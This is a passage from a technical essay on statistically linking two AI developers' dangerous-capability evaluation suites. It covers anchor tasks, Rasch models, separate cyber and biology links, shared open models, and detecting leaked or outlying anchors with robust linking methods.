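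Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker found almost the opposite. They studied four real licensing and certification exams, each with 35 to 100 questions and 4 to 11 content areas. For each exam, they randomly split the people who had taken a single form into two groups and equated the form to itself, so a perfect method would leave every score unchanged. They tested seven anchor sets per exam. Some matched the exam's content, some nearly matched it, and some contained questions from only one content area (or two, on one exam where no single area had enough questions).

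With the Rasch model, the sets from one or two areas misplaced the pass mark by at most 0.03 logits. The largest error, 0.09 logits, came from a set of six questions that matched the exam's content. Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker conclude that anchors may not need to match the content of an exam that measures a single ability, and that using every shared question may be better than using a smaller, balanced set.

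The division of anchors between content areas also mattered little in Cao's simulation. Each test had 54 questions, divided equally between two content areas, and 18 of them were anchors. Cao split the anchors 9 and 9, 12 and 6, or 18 and 0 between the areas, with 3,000 simulated test takers in each group. In one set of conditions, the second group was half a standard deviation more able than the first, and the two content abilities correlated at 0.75. The method underestimated the second group's scores by an average of 4.74 points out of 72 with balanced anchors and 5.00 points when one area had no anchors, so most of the error did not come from content imbalance.

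The formula for the bias explains why both Cao and the team of Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker found so little effect of anchor content. A random split produces two groups that are about equally good in every content area, so anchors from any one area will give the right answer, however many abilities the exam measures. In Cao's simulation, the second group led by half a standard deviation in both areas, so the choice of area again made no difference. Cao suggests this equal lead as one possible reason for the result and adds that earlier researchers, including Klein and Jarjoura, had attributed the effect of content to differences in how well the groups did in each area.

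Cao also suggests that the two content abilities were too closely correlated for the mix to matter. A high correlation means that people who are good at one area tend to be good at the other, but a group's average lead can still differ between the two, since its teachers may have spent more time on one of them.

Cao cites two more studies, Gao, Hanson and Harris (1999) and Hanick and Huang (2002), in which content alone had little effect. In a third, Petersen, Marco and Stewart (1982) found that anchors of the wrong difficulty did more harm than a moderate mismatch in content. But the cyber shares of A's and B's suites differ by 37 percentage points, which is more than a moderate mismatch.

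### Whether AI developers' models differ in profile

The exam studies suggest that A and B need to worry about content only if the lead of A's models over B's varies from domain to domain. AI companies choose their own training data and priorities, so A and B resemble two schools with different curricula more than two random halves of one class.

Ho and colleagues found some signs of this when they linked AI benchmarks. Their method gives each AI model a single capability number and predicts its score on every benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. Some of the remaining errors differed by company. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted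 and several Claude models did worse.

Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise their models for different things. They chose the two benchmarks as examples of failed predictions. Some of the scores also come from outside sources that tested different models with different software, so a model could score higher than predicted because it had better tools.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) finds a similar pattern in essentially the same data. A single dimension of general capability dominates the scores. The main remaining pattern is what Ho and colleagues call "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding but weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models. General capability does not bias a link, because it raises a model's results in every domain, but Claudiness could, because it raises one developer's results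 in some domains and lowers them in others. If coding skill carries over to hacking, a developer with this profile might have a larger lead in cyber than in biology, but neither coding nor image benchmarks directly test whether this happens.

At first sight, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026) is more reassuring. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them in detail. For capabilities, the benchmarks' labels made little difference. Reasoning benchmarks produced rankings of the models that were about as similar to those from knowledge benchmarks as to those from other reasoning benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also fitted Rasch models to pairs of benchmarks, once giving each AI model a single ability and once giving it a separate ability for each benchmark. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, separate abilities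 improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a scale from 0.5 (guesswork) to 1 (perfect).

A and B may still need to account for domains. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything. Such a wide range could easily hide a difference of about one logit between two leading developers' profiles. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate general ability from what each benchmark specifically measures.

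They also found that benchmarks with the same safety label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently. One widely used measure of bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, probably because its questions require careful reasoning about ambiguous situations. Similarly, a task that A files under biology may mainly test whether a model can follow a long document. A and B should agree on which tasks count as cyber and which as biology before either runs the anchors.

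A and B can use the anchors to test whether their profiles differ, but 12 anchors are enough to detect only a large difference. With six anchors in each domain, they would have about a 70 percent chance of detecting the 1.5-logit gap between A's lead in cyber and its lead in biology. If the gap were half as large, the chance would be about 25 percent, so a nonsignificant result wouldn't justify ignoring the domains.

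### Linking each domain separately

A and B can avoid the problem by giving each domain its own linking constant. The cyber anchors then place all models on a cyber scale and the biology anchors place them on a biology scale, so the number of tasks of each kind in a suite no longer matters.

For release decisions, a separate link for each domain is much safer than a combined link. A combined link with A's weights puts B's models half a logit behind A's in both domains. In biology they are actually half a logit ahead, so the link understates their ability by a full logit, twice the tolerance. One of B's models could then exceed A's danger threshold for biology and still look safe. In cyber, the same link overstates the ability of B's models by half a logit, which could cause a false alarm. Using B's weights would reduce the error in biology to 0.45 logits but increase the error in cyber to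 1.05. A model's ability in biology doesn't change how much it can help someone attack a computer network.

The drawback is that each domain needs a full set of anchors. If A and B split 12 anchors into 8 cyber and 4 biology, the linking errors are 0.8/√8 = 0.28 and 0.8/√4 = 0.40 logits before run noise. The half-widths are 0.55 and 0.78, or 0.64 and 0.90 with run noise, so neither domain meets the tolerance of ±0.5. A and B would need 13 anchors in each domain (26 in total), or 16 in each (32 in total) if they also allow for error in estimating the spread. B has only 15 cyber tasks, so at least one of 16 cyber anchors would have to come from outside B's suite.

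If the developers can't include that many anchors, they can put more in the domain where a mistake is more likely to matter. Suppose B's next model is close to the biology threshold and far below the cyber one. Eight biology anchors and four cyber anchors would then make more sense than the reverse, even though A's suite is mostly cyber.

### Reweighting the anchors or agreeing on common weights

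Reweighting the anchor results takes fewer resources. A and B calculate the average lead in each domain, then combine the averages using their own weights. If the leads are 1.0 and −0.5, A's weights give a combined lead of 0.5 and B's give −0.05. Both figures can come from the same anchors, so the mix of domains in the anchors doesn't have to match either suite, as long as both domains are well represented.

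The next table shows the half-width of each estimate for three ways of dividing 12 anchors, including run noise.

| Cyber and biology anchors | Cyber alone | Biology alone | A's weights | B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | ±0.64 | ±0.90 | ±0.52 | ±0.66 |
| 6 and 6 | ±0.73 | ±0.73 | ±0.55 | ±0.56 |
| 4 and 8 | ±0.90 | ±0.64 | ±0.64 | ±0.52 |

The even split works almost equally well for both suites. A and B lose very little precision compared with anchors tailored to one suite, because the two domain averages are equally reliable and neither suite relies on just one of them. But reweighting can't make up for a domain with hardly any anchors. With 11 cyber anchors and one biology anchor, the half-width for B's weights would be ±1.27, because 70 percent of the result would depend on a single task.

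A and B could also agree on one set of weights for both suites. With equal weights and an even split, A's lead would be 0.25 ± 0.52. They would then have a single figure to publish, but it would describe a mix of tasks that neither developer runs. A developer whose models are strong in cyber also has a reason to argue for or against weighting cyber heavily, depending on whether it wants them to look capable or safe.

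The number of tasks in each domain is a poor basis for common weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would double its weight in their analysis, even though the questions would be the same. B's count of 35 biology tasks may reflect how easy biology questions are to write more than how much biology matters. A and B could base the weights on expected harm instead, but they would have to defend their estimate and commit to it before seeing the results.

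Reweighting can also show whether a ranking depends on which suite's weights are used. If A's models are ahead under both sets of weights, the order is the same either way. In the invented example they are ahead under only one, so A and B should report the two domains separately instead of naming a winner.

### Giving each model several abilities

Statisticians can also fit a model in which each AI model has several abilities. The simplest version is a Rasch model that uses cyber ability for cyber tasks and biology ability for biology tasks:

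ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θ_cyber − b  or  ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θ_biology − b

This still requires one linking constant per ability, so it gives the same answer as separate links for tasks that draw on a single ability. It is more useful for tasks that draw on both abilities, such as writing software to plan a laboratory procedure. A's models would appear 0.25 logits ahead on a task that depended equally on the two abilities, and A and B can account for that in the statistical model if they know how much each ability contributes.

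It can also borrow information between domains. If developers who lead in cyber usually lead in biology too, results in cyber provide some evidence about biology, and A and B might need fewer anchors. They would have to learn how strong this relationship is from other companies' models, since they have only one pair of leads between them. Borrowing also pulls the two estimates towards each other. For a pair of developers as unusual as A and B, this could hide part of the 1.5-logit difference they are trying to measure.

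Researchers disagree on how many abilities such a model should have. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three abilities behind language models' scores, with Ilić (2023), who found only one. A and B are unlikely to settle this with 12 anchors if analysts can't settle it with large collections of benchmark results.

For a rough comparison, developers A and B would do best with six anchors in each domain, two from each of the three difficulty bands, and with results reported separately under A's weights and B's weights. For a release decision, they need a separate link for each domain, with 13 to 16 anchors per domain. The statistical model with several abilities is worth using only if many tasks mix domains or many other developers join the link.

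### Questions and long agent tasks

The format of a task can matter as much as its domain. Suppose most of A's cyber tasks are long agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to move through a simulated network, and most of B's are questions with short answers. Questions are easier to share and cost less to run, so A and B might use only questions as anchors. If A's lead is 0.4 logits on cyber questions and 1.6 on agent tasks, its average lead is 1.0 logits when the two formats are equally common. Using only questions as anchors would understate that average by 0.6 logits.

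Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's format strongly affected how it ranked models. They compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used multiple-choice answers, free answers checked against a key, or free answers scored by another language model. Two benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models similarly, and this effect was about twice as strong as that of measuring the same concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between scoring by a language model and all other scoring, the figure for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings. They left out tasks with more than one exchange, so they did not compare questions with agent tasks, where the difference could well be greater.

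Studies of exams have found that the format of anchor questions matters when different formats measure different abilities. Cao cites a simulation by Tate (2000) in which multiple-choice anchors linked two mixed-format exams well if multiple-choice and written questions measured the same ability, but caused serious errors if they didn't. In Cao's own simulation, six of the 54 questions required written answers. When format strongly influenced the answers and the groups differed in ability, using only multiple-choice anchors increased the average underestimate from 4.28 to 4.79 points, while leaving one content area out of the anchors increased it only to 4.47.

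A and B can't give every combination of domain and format its own link. Two domains and two formats make four combinations, so 12 anchors would provide three for each, with a half-width of about 1.04 logits. Including both formats within each domain and reweighting them to match the suite in question is more practical. Agent tasks often share an environment, so three of them may provide less information than three separate questions.

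### Domains that only one suite covers

Suppose A adds ten tasks that test whether a model can manipulate people, and B has nothing similar. If A and B fit a single Rasch model to all their results, they can use it to predict how B's models would do on these tasks. The prediction assumes that A's lead in manipulation equals its lead on the anchors, but A and B have no data to test this. A's lead is 1.0 in one of the domains they have measured and −0.5 in the other, so they have little basis for guessing its lead in a third.

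Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker suggest that an exam board might be able to keep its existing scale after adding or removing a content area. Their groups were random halves of the same population, so they would have shown no gap on a new content area either. Applying the suggestion to two developers is much riskier because their models may have different strengths.

B could run some of A's manipulation tasks on its own models as external anchors. Manipulation would need as many anchors as any other domain, and A would have written all of them, so they might consistently favour one side. If B can't or won't run them, A should report its manipulation results on its own scale and leave them out of any combined comparison with B.

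## Allowing for the small number of models

The rules for anchors come from exams with hundreds or thousands of test takers, and few of the studies behind them used groups smaller than 50. A developer may have only four or five models worth comparing, several of them versions of one another.

If four models each attempt an anchor ten times, the developer gets 40 results, as many as from 40 students who each answer once. Run noise is about the same in both cases. But the students' different strengths and gaps largely cancel out in the group's average, while the models' cancel out less because there are at most four different sets of them. More runs per model would reduce the run noise, but not the error from having so few models.

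Versions of the same model count for even less. If a task that is unusually easy for one of B's models tends to be unusually easy for the others, with a correlation of r, the formula for tasks that share an environment also applies. At r = 0.8, four models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and adding more versions could not raise this above 1.25.

The earlier figure of 13 anchors is for the worst case, r = 1, in which all of a developer's models share the same peculiarities. A and B would need 12 anchors at r = 0.8 and 10 at r = 0.5. So the shortage of models hardly changes the number of anchors needed for a Rasch link. It is a bigger problem when A and B try to estimate more than a single shift.

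### What a handful of models can support

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well the statistical models behind linking work on AI data. They simulated results under three common statistical models, using question difficulties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They compared four estimation tools, from the classical methods exam boards use to a neural network, across 18,000 conditions. The classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable question estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or abilities did not follow a bell curve.

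A and B would have both problems, since they have few models and the versions cluster together. But their suites have only about 100 tasks in total, so they don't need the faster tools. They can also choose the statistical model with the fewest parameters to estimate.

The Rasch model estimates only each task's difficulty, while the next simplest model, often called 2PL, also estimates a slope. Suppose A's four models have abilities with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and each succeeds in about half of its ten runs at a task. The task's estimated slope would have a standard error of about 0.7, so A could not tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 0. A hundred runs per model would in theory reduce the standard error to 0.23, but if one model were unusually good or bad at the task, that could easily be mistaken for a steep or shallow slope.

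*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shows that a 2PL fit can fail with 15 models. The paper's Rasch fit converged and kept the models in the same order as their scores. Its 2PL fit did not converge and spread the models' abilities over 27 units, from −15.9 to 11.1. The ranking still correlated at 0.986, but such a scale would be useless for linking. The paper cites a traditional minimum of 200 test takers for a stable 2PL fit.

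Leaving out the slopes may make little difference. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) fitted models with and without slopes to repeated runs on coding, mathematics and logic problems. The two difficulty rankings correlated at 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94 respectively. This supports using the Rasch model to rank tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the model gets the distances between their difficulties right, which also matters for a link.

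Some researchers keep the slopes and stabilise their estimates with priors, which are assumptions that pull each estimate towards a typical value. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) does this because AI benchmarks often have far more questions than models, whereas human tests usually have far more test-takers than questions. With four models, the results would depend heavily on the priors.

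Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, is more optimistic about small numbers. One of his simulations tested eight security products against six kinds of attack, but left out a third of the combinations and gave a weak product only easy attacks. Ranking the products by average score correlated 0.81 with their true order, while a 2PL model with priors recovered the order perfectly. Kang gave each tested combination 500 trials and generated the results from the same model that he fitted, so no product had peculiarities of its own. Like Johanson's four-anchor simulation, this shows that a small number is enough when chance is the only source of error.

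A and B can roughly estimate how far their own results depart from that ideal. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranks models by overall success and then counts how often the stronger of two models does worse on a question. Under the Rasch model, only chance can cause this. The count means little for two models with nearly equal scores, because chance alone will often reverse their order on a question.

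### A stretch between two versions of one test

A and B must estimate at least a single shift, but that may not be enough. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines the evidence behind forecasts of AI progress. One of its examples is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR replaced version 1.0 of this measure with version 1.1, and seven AI systems had results on both.

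Costa plotted the new results against the old on a logarithmic scale, where the slope would be 1 if the two versions differed only by a shift. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95 percent interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. Leaving out any one system gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system accounts for the slope being above 1.

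Seven systems are too few to measure a stretch well. If the true slope were 1.206, a study of this size would detect the stretch only 63 percent of the time. Costa calculates that detecting a 10 percent departure from a pure shift would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread of scores. If the scores were spread over twice as wide a range, about ten systems would be enough, so A and B would learn more by adding a much weaker older model than by adding another version of their best one.

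Costa also notes that his method treats the old results as exact. Errors in those results normally make the estimated slope too small, so the real stretch could be larger.

Whether two tests differ by a shift also depends on the scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in logits but 1.31 in percentages. This mildly supports linking the tests in logits, but the interval for the logit slope ran from 0.79 to 1.16, and Costa stresses that the two benchmarks test partly different things.

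Costa's figure of 1.206 refers to task length, not logits, but suppose for illustration that one logit on B's scale equals 1.206 logits on A's. As with the 20 percent stretch considered earlier, a link that assumes a pure shift is off by about 0.2 logits for every logit from the anchors' average difficulty, so at 2.5 logits the error exceeds the tolerance of ±0.5. With the three bands of anchors recommended earlier, and at the *BRIDGE* rate of progress, B's best model would reach that distance in about two years. The link would then make the model look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous mistake. At the upper end of Costa's interval, the error would reach the tolerance at only 1.3 logits, while at the lower end it would never matter.

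A and B could estimate the stretch from their anchors and correct for it, but with 12 anchors in three bands the estimate has a standard error of 23 percent. If the true stretch is 20 percent, the correction adds slightly more error on average than it removes. They would do better to keep the anchors close to the models they want to compare, and to report how much the result would change if the scale were stretched by 20 percent.

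### Small samples in human testing

Exam boards with few candidates have looked for ways to make up for missing data. *Recent Scaling, Linking, & Equating Related Publications* (2022), a bibliography from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), summarises several of their methods.

Kim, Livingston and Lewis (2011) used "collateral information" from earlier links between other forms of the same test. Their method pulls an uncertain new link towards an estimate based on those earlier links. They tried it with 10 to 200 people on the new form and 200 on the old one. When the two forms were about equally hard, as in the earlier links, the method improved accuracy for new-form samples of 50 or fewer. When the new form was much harder, it made the link less accurate.

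Kim, von Davier and Haberman (2011) ran into a similar failure with 19 to 70 test takers. They averaged an ordinary link with one based on the assumption that the two forms were equally hard. The forms differed markedly in difficulty, so the assumption introduced a large bias. A's and B's suites differ by 1.3 logits, by the crude estimate from the first example. Giving the equal-difficulty link 40 percent of the weight would shift the result by about half a logit.

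Other studies applied ordinary methods to very small groups. O'Neill, Gregg and Peabody (2020) repeatedly drew samples of 20 to 200 people from 9,678 and fitted the Rasch model to each. The difficulty estimates became less stable in small samples, but people's estimated abilities hardly changed. Furter and Dwyer (2020) studied groups as small as ten people. With three of four ways of choosing anchors, a simpler method that adjusts average scores did slightly better than the Rasch model. The Rasch model did slightly better when the anchors were close in difficulty to the pass mark. This supports placing some of A and B's anchors near the danger threshold.

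These successes are less reassuring than they look, because more runs can't remove the peculiarities that A and B's models share. More runs can reduce chance error, and ten runs of one model produce as much of it as ten people answering once. Goodman, Dallas and Fan (2020) simulated groups of fewer than 20 test takers and found that adding test takers and adding anchors helped most. A and B can't easily add models of their own, so their remaining option is to add anchors.

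Collateral information could still help if many developers joined the link. Suppose the gaps between other pairs of leading developers had a standard deviation of 0.5 logits around their average. Pulling A and B's estimate towards that average would narrow the interval from ±0.52 to ±0.46 with 12 anchors, and from ±0.90 to ±0.66 with four. But if B's models were 1.5 logits further ahead of A's than that average, the method would understate B's lead by 0.33 logits with 12 anchors and 0.69 with four. A and B shouldn't use the method near a threshold, because a hazard test should detect unusually capable models.

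### Running the same models on both suites

The main alternative is to share models. Suppose A and B both download an openly available model, C, and run it on their whole suites. A measures how far its models are ahead of C on all 60 of its tasks, and B does the same on all 50 of its own. The gap between the developers is then

A − B = (A − C, on A's suite) − (B − C, on B's suite)

Every task now contributes to the link, including the 90 or so that contribute nothing when each developer runs only its own models. Neither developer has to show its tasks to the other, which matters most for biology. An open model's weights also stay the same, so anyone with access to the suites can repeat the measurement years later.

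The next table compares designs with a separate link for each domain. As before, it assumes that the interaction between two developers has a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, with each developer contributing half of the variance. It also assumes that the common models come from different developers, run each task ten times and succeed about half the time.

| Design | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
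| 6 anchors per domain | ±0.73 | ±0.73 |
| 13 anchors per domain | ±0.50 | ±0.50 |
| 1 common model, no anchors | ±0.63 | ±0.59 |
| 3 common models, no anchors | ±0.48 | ±0.45 |
| 3 common models and 6 anchors per domain | ±0.45 | ±0.42 |

Three common models do about as well as 26 anchors, but using them requires 3,300 extra runs if no tasks are shared. The models also have to be capable enough for the tasks. If their ability were 2 logits below the tasks' difficulty, they would succeed only 12 percent of the time, and the half-widths without anchors would grow to 0.55 and 0.50. Any stretch between the scales also does more harm when the common models are weak, because the link has to extend further from C's ability to that of A's and B's best models.

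With three common models, a link between the whole suites would have a half-width of only 0.30 logits, but it would depend on which domains those models are strong in. The share of cyber tasks is 37 percentage points higher in A's suite than in B's, so replacing the common models with others whose advantage in cyber over biology is one logit greater would move the result by 0.37 logits, even if A's and B's own models stayed the same. Linking each domain separately avoids this.

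Linking through common models does not remove a developer's home advantage on its own tasks. A's staff write tasks while watching A's models attempt them, and they tune the software tools to those models. Suppose A's tasks favor A's models over everyone else's by 0.6 logits, and B's tasks favor B's models by 0.2. Linking through the common models then overstates A's lead by 0.4 logits. Adding more tasks or common models does not reduce this error, because neither developer runs the other's tasks.

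Drawing anchors equally from both developers would halve the error to 0.2 logits, because B's tasks partly offset A's. The developers can also use these anchors to detect the problem, because A's lead would be 0.8 logits larger on the anchors A wrote than on those B wrote. They can't detect it using common models if each developer runs only its own suite.

The largest link through shared models was built under much easier conditions. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li and colleagues divided each of five benchmarks into subsets of questions and linked the subsets through 3,467 to 4,680 models, all of which had answered every question. The linking models came from the same population as the models the researchers wanted to measure. A and B would share perhaps three models, none made by either company.

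Li and colleagues tested their question estimates on models they had not used to fit them. They fitted the questions to 3,296 models, leaving out all 321 in the Mixtral family, and then measured the Mixtral models with a short test. In the most precise version of that test, the average error in ability was 0.091 on a scale running roughly from −3 to 3, compared with 0.084 for a random sample of models, so the estimates transferred well to this one unfamiliar family. When they fitted the questions to models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the error was 0.126, 50% higher than for the random sample. This suggests that A and B would need to renew their common models as their own models improve.

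Costa recommends that evaluators repeatedly test a panel of open models chosen to cover a range of ability and several model families. The public record falls far short of this, since none of the 35 open models in his sample had a METR time horizon, while 26 of the 27 closed ones did.

For a release decision, A and B could combine six anchors in each domain with three common models from different developers. This meets the tolerance of ±0.5 with fewer than half of the 26 anchors they would otherwise need, as long as the common models succeed on a fair share of the tasks. Dropping the anchors would reduce precision by only a few hundredths of a logit, but A and B would then be unable to detect a home advantage.

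## Checking the anchors after the runs and dropping those that fail

Once A and B have run the anchors, some anchors will show a larger or smaller gap between the two developers' models than the rest do. Usually this is ordinary developer-by-task interaction, which the linking error already covers. But an anchor can also be faulty, for example because its solution was in one developer's training data. A and B need to find the faulty anchors without dropping the sound ones.

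### Confirming that both developers ran the same task

For the first check, A and B should use their records, not their results, to compare how they ran each anchor: the tools, token budget (how much text a model may process and produce), number of attempts, agent software (the program that lets a model use tools and work in steps), grader and refusal settings.

Any of these can distort the comparison. Suppose developer A scores each attempt separately, while developer B counts a success if any of three attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time under A's rule would score 66 percent under B's, a difference of 1.5 logits.

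Changing the grader can also matter when the grader is an AI model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models comply with harmful requests, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the grader. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 in grading GPT-4o mini's answers, the share rated unsafe rose from 6.6 to 9.7 percent. That is a rise of about 0.42 logits, most of A and B's tolerance.

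A mismatch that affects every anchor equally, such as a larger token budget for B's models, looks just like higher ability in the results. A and B therefore need complete records. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, proposes a format that stores the original task separately from the version the model received, along with the test conditions, the response and its score. The paper recommends that developers publish such records where law and ethics allow. For hazard tasks, A and B would probably exchange the records privately.

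### Finding the anchors that disagree

Next, A and B plot each anchor's logit for A's models against its logit for B's. If the two scales differ only by a shift, the points should scatter around a line with a slope of 1. Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Equating/Linking with Anchors* (2004) advises rescaling one set of results if the slope differs noticeably from 1. With only 12 anchors, one faulty anchor can change the slope, so A and B should also fit the line without each suspicious anchor.

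Suppose that on 11 of the 12 anchors, B's logit minus A's has these values (all invented): −2.0, −1.5, −1.3, −0.9, −0.7, −0.5, −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. Their average is −0.5. On the twelfth anchor the difference is −3.5, because A's models saw the solution in training. Averaging all 12 anchors gives a linking constant of −0.75.

A and B compare each anchor with the average of the other 11 and flag any that differ by more than two standard errors. With four models a side, ten runs each and an interaction of 0.8 logits, the standard error of this difference is 0.96 logits, so the cutoff is 1.9. They flag the leaked anchor, which is 3.0 logits from the average of the others. They also flag the anchor at 1.2 logits, because the leaked anchor has lowered the average it is compared with, putting it 2.1 logits away. Once they remove the leaked anchor, the one at 1.2 is only 1.87 logits from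 the average of the rest, just inside the new cutoff of 1.92. They should therefore deal with the most extreme anchor first and then repeat the check.

Each anchor's distance has to be measured against the other anchors and the planned spread. If the average and standard deviation include the anchor being checked, a faulty anchor can inflate the spread and go undetected. In a set of five, no anchor can then be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the average.

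Rasch Measurement Transactions describes a stricter test, in which an anchor is dropped from the link if measurement error alone could not explain its distance. That suits exams whose shared questions should have kept the same difficulty. A and B expect real interaction, so about a third of sound anchors would fail the test. Running each model 100 times instead of ten would reduce run noise so much that almost three quarters would fail.

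Even the wider cutoff flags at least one anchor in more than 40 percent of sets in which all 12 anchors are sound. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate an anchor but not to drop it.

A and B then recalculate the link without each anchor in turn, as in the jackknife. The constant is −0.50 without the leaked anchor and −0.93 without the anchor at 1.2. A developer who could choose which of the two to drop could move the result by 0.43 logits. To prevent this, A and B should write down, before the runs, the cutoff, the evidence that would justify removing an anchor, who decides, and how many anchors must remain for the link to count.

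### Four reasons why an anchor may misbehave

| Cause | What to look for | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The task leaked into one developer's training data | The model gives the solution without working it out, and does much worse on a rewritten version | Drop the anchor |
| One developer's agent software suits the task | The advantage disappears when both use the same software | Rerun with common software, or drop |
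| A safety filter blocked the task | The logs show refusals or interrupted runs | Rerun without the filter, or drop |
| One developer's models are better at this kind of work | The advantage remains on similar new tasks under equal conditions | Keep the anchor |

The first three causes are faults in the measurement. A model that has memorised a solution may be unable to solve the next task of the same kind. An advantage from agent software may disappear when an attacker uses the model with other software, and an attacker may find a way round a safety filter. The case for removing an anchor because of agent software is weaker if A supplies the same software to its customers, since attackers could then use it too. A and B should agree beforehand whether they are comparing models alone or models with their usual software.

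The fourth cause is part of what A and B want to measure. Suppose A's models are 2 logits better at one hacking technique than their general ability predicts, and 3 of the 12 anchors use it. If a quarter of the attacks that matter also use it, the technique contributes 0.5 logits to A's lead. Dropping the three anchors would remove that contribution and shift the link by the entire tolerance. If all the marked anchors come from one domain, the two developers' models may have different strengths across domains, and a separate link for each domain would handle that better.

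Huang et al. (2024) make a similar distinction for international school tests. They suggest removing questions that favour one group for invalid reasons, and adjusting for or even ignoring differences that have presumably valid reasons. But if A and B adjust an anchor task by giving it one difficulty for A's models and another for B's, it no longer links their suites. They can keep the task in both suites' scores, but they can't use it to measure the gap between the developers. *Differential Item Functioning* also warns that removing questions can reduce a test's coverage of its content, and that the statistic alone isn't enough to decide what to do with a question.

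Dropping real differences also makes the link look more certain than it is. Suppose all 12 anchors are sound and their differences follow a bell curve. If A and B drop the two highest and the two lowest, the remaining eight agree more closely, and the usual formula gives a 95 percent interval with a half-width of about 0.37 logits. The half-width should be about 0.54, slightly wider than the 0.52 they had with all 12, so their interval would miss the true constant almost one time in five.

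Finding the cause isn't always possible. Among the 50 prompts that differed most between English and another language, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, such as "hot-wire a car" translated as "warm a car". About two would be expected by chance. They also had native speakers examine 30 extreme prompts with perfect translations. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, which left 18 without such an explanation.

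Reviewers may find something odd in the logs of any anchor they search, so A and B should give them the marked anchors and some unmarked ones without saying which are which. If the reviewers find no fault in a marked anchor, A and B should keep it and publish the link both with and without it.

### Giving outliers less weight

The next table shows how a single leaked anchor could affect a release decision. The anchor is 3 logits too easy for A's models, and the link places B's next model at 0.7 on A's scale, below the danger threshold of 1.

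| Number of anchors | Shift in the plain average | True position of B's model | Shift in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.30 | about 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.95 | about 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.85 | about 0.06 |

With five anchors, the leak makes a model that has crossed the threshold look safe. The median (the middle value) moves less because it doesn't depend on how far away the leaked anchor is.

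Using the median is a simple form of robust linking, which limits the influence of outlying anchors. Robitzsch studies several others in *Robust and Nonrobust Linking of Two Groups for the Rasch Model*, including averages that leave out extreme anchors and a method called bisquare linking. The bisquare method gives an anchor at distance r from the estimated constant the weight

w = (1 − (r/k)²)²

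if r is less than a cutoff k, and no weight beyond it. The analyst recalculates the constant with these weights, measures the distances again and repeats until the result settles. With 12 anchors and a conventional cutoff of 4.3 logits, the leaked anchor gets less than a third of full weight and shifts the link by only about 0.08 logits.

This protection makes the link less precise when no anchor is faulty. The bisquare method increases the half-width only from 0.52 to about 0.53 logits, but the median increases it to about 0.62. To reach ±0.5 with the median, A and B would need 20 anchors instead of 13. Robust linking also needs its own calculation of linking error. *Estimation of standard error, linking error and total error* (Robitzsch, 2024) provides this calculation for several methods.

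Robust linking works best when most anchors agree and only a few are clearly wrong. *Differential Item Functioning* gives an example with five questions, three of them sound and two that favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. The median difference is 0, which is correct, while the average is off by 0.28. But if one of the three sound questions also favoured that group by 0.6 logits, the median would be off by 0.6 and the average by only 0.4, and the two remaining sound questions would look faulty.

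Robitzsch distinguishes balanced differences, which cancel out on average, from unbalanced ones, which favour one group. Unbalanced differences are manageable if a few outliers cause them, but not if most anchors favour the same group. *Differential Item Functioning* lists the latter case as an unsolved problem for methods that try to find sound anchors from the results alone. *Robust mean geometric mean and robust Haberman linking with invariant item discriminations* (Robitzsch, 2026) still assumes that only a few questions differ between groups.

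Run noise also makes it harder to tell faulty anchors from sound ones. *Bias reduction in robust mean-geometric mean linking via SIMEX* reports that this can bias robust links. SIMEX reduces the bias by adding extra noise, measuring how the estimate changes, and extrapolating back to zero noise.

The choice of linking method can also change the conclusion. Robitzsch found that it can affect country averages in PISA. Robust linking treats a leak and a real difference in skill the same way, so it may discount the differences A and B want to measure. Their main result should be the plain average of the anchors they have kept, with the bisquare result as a check. If the two differ by more than a small fraction of the tolerance, they need to find out why.

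### A test with planted faults

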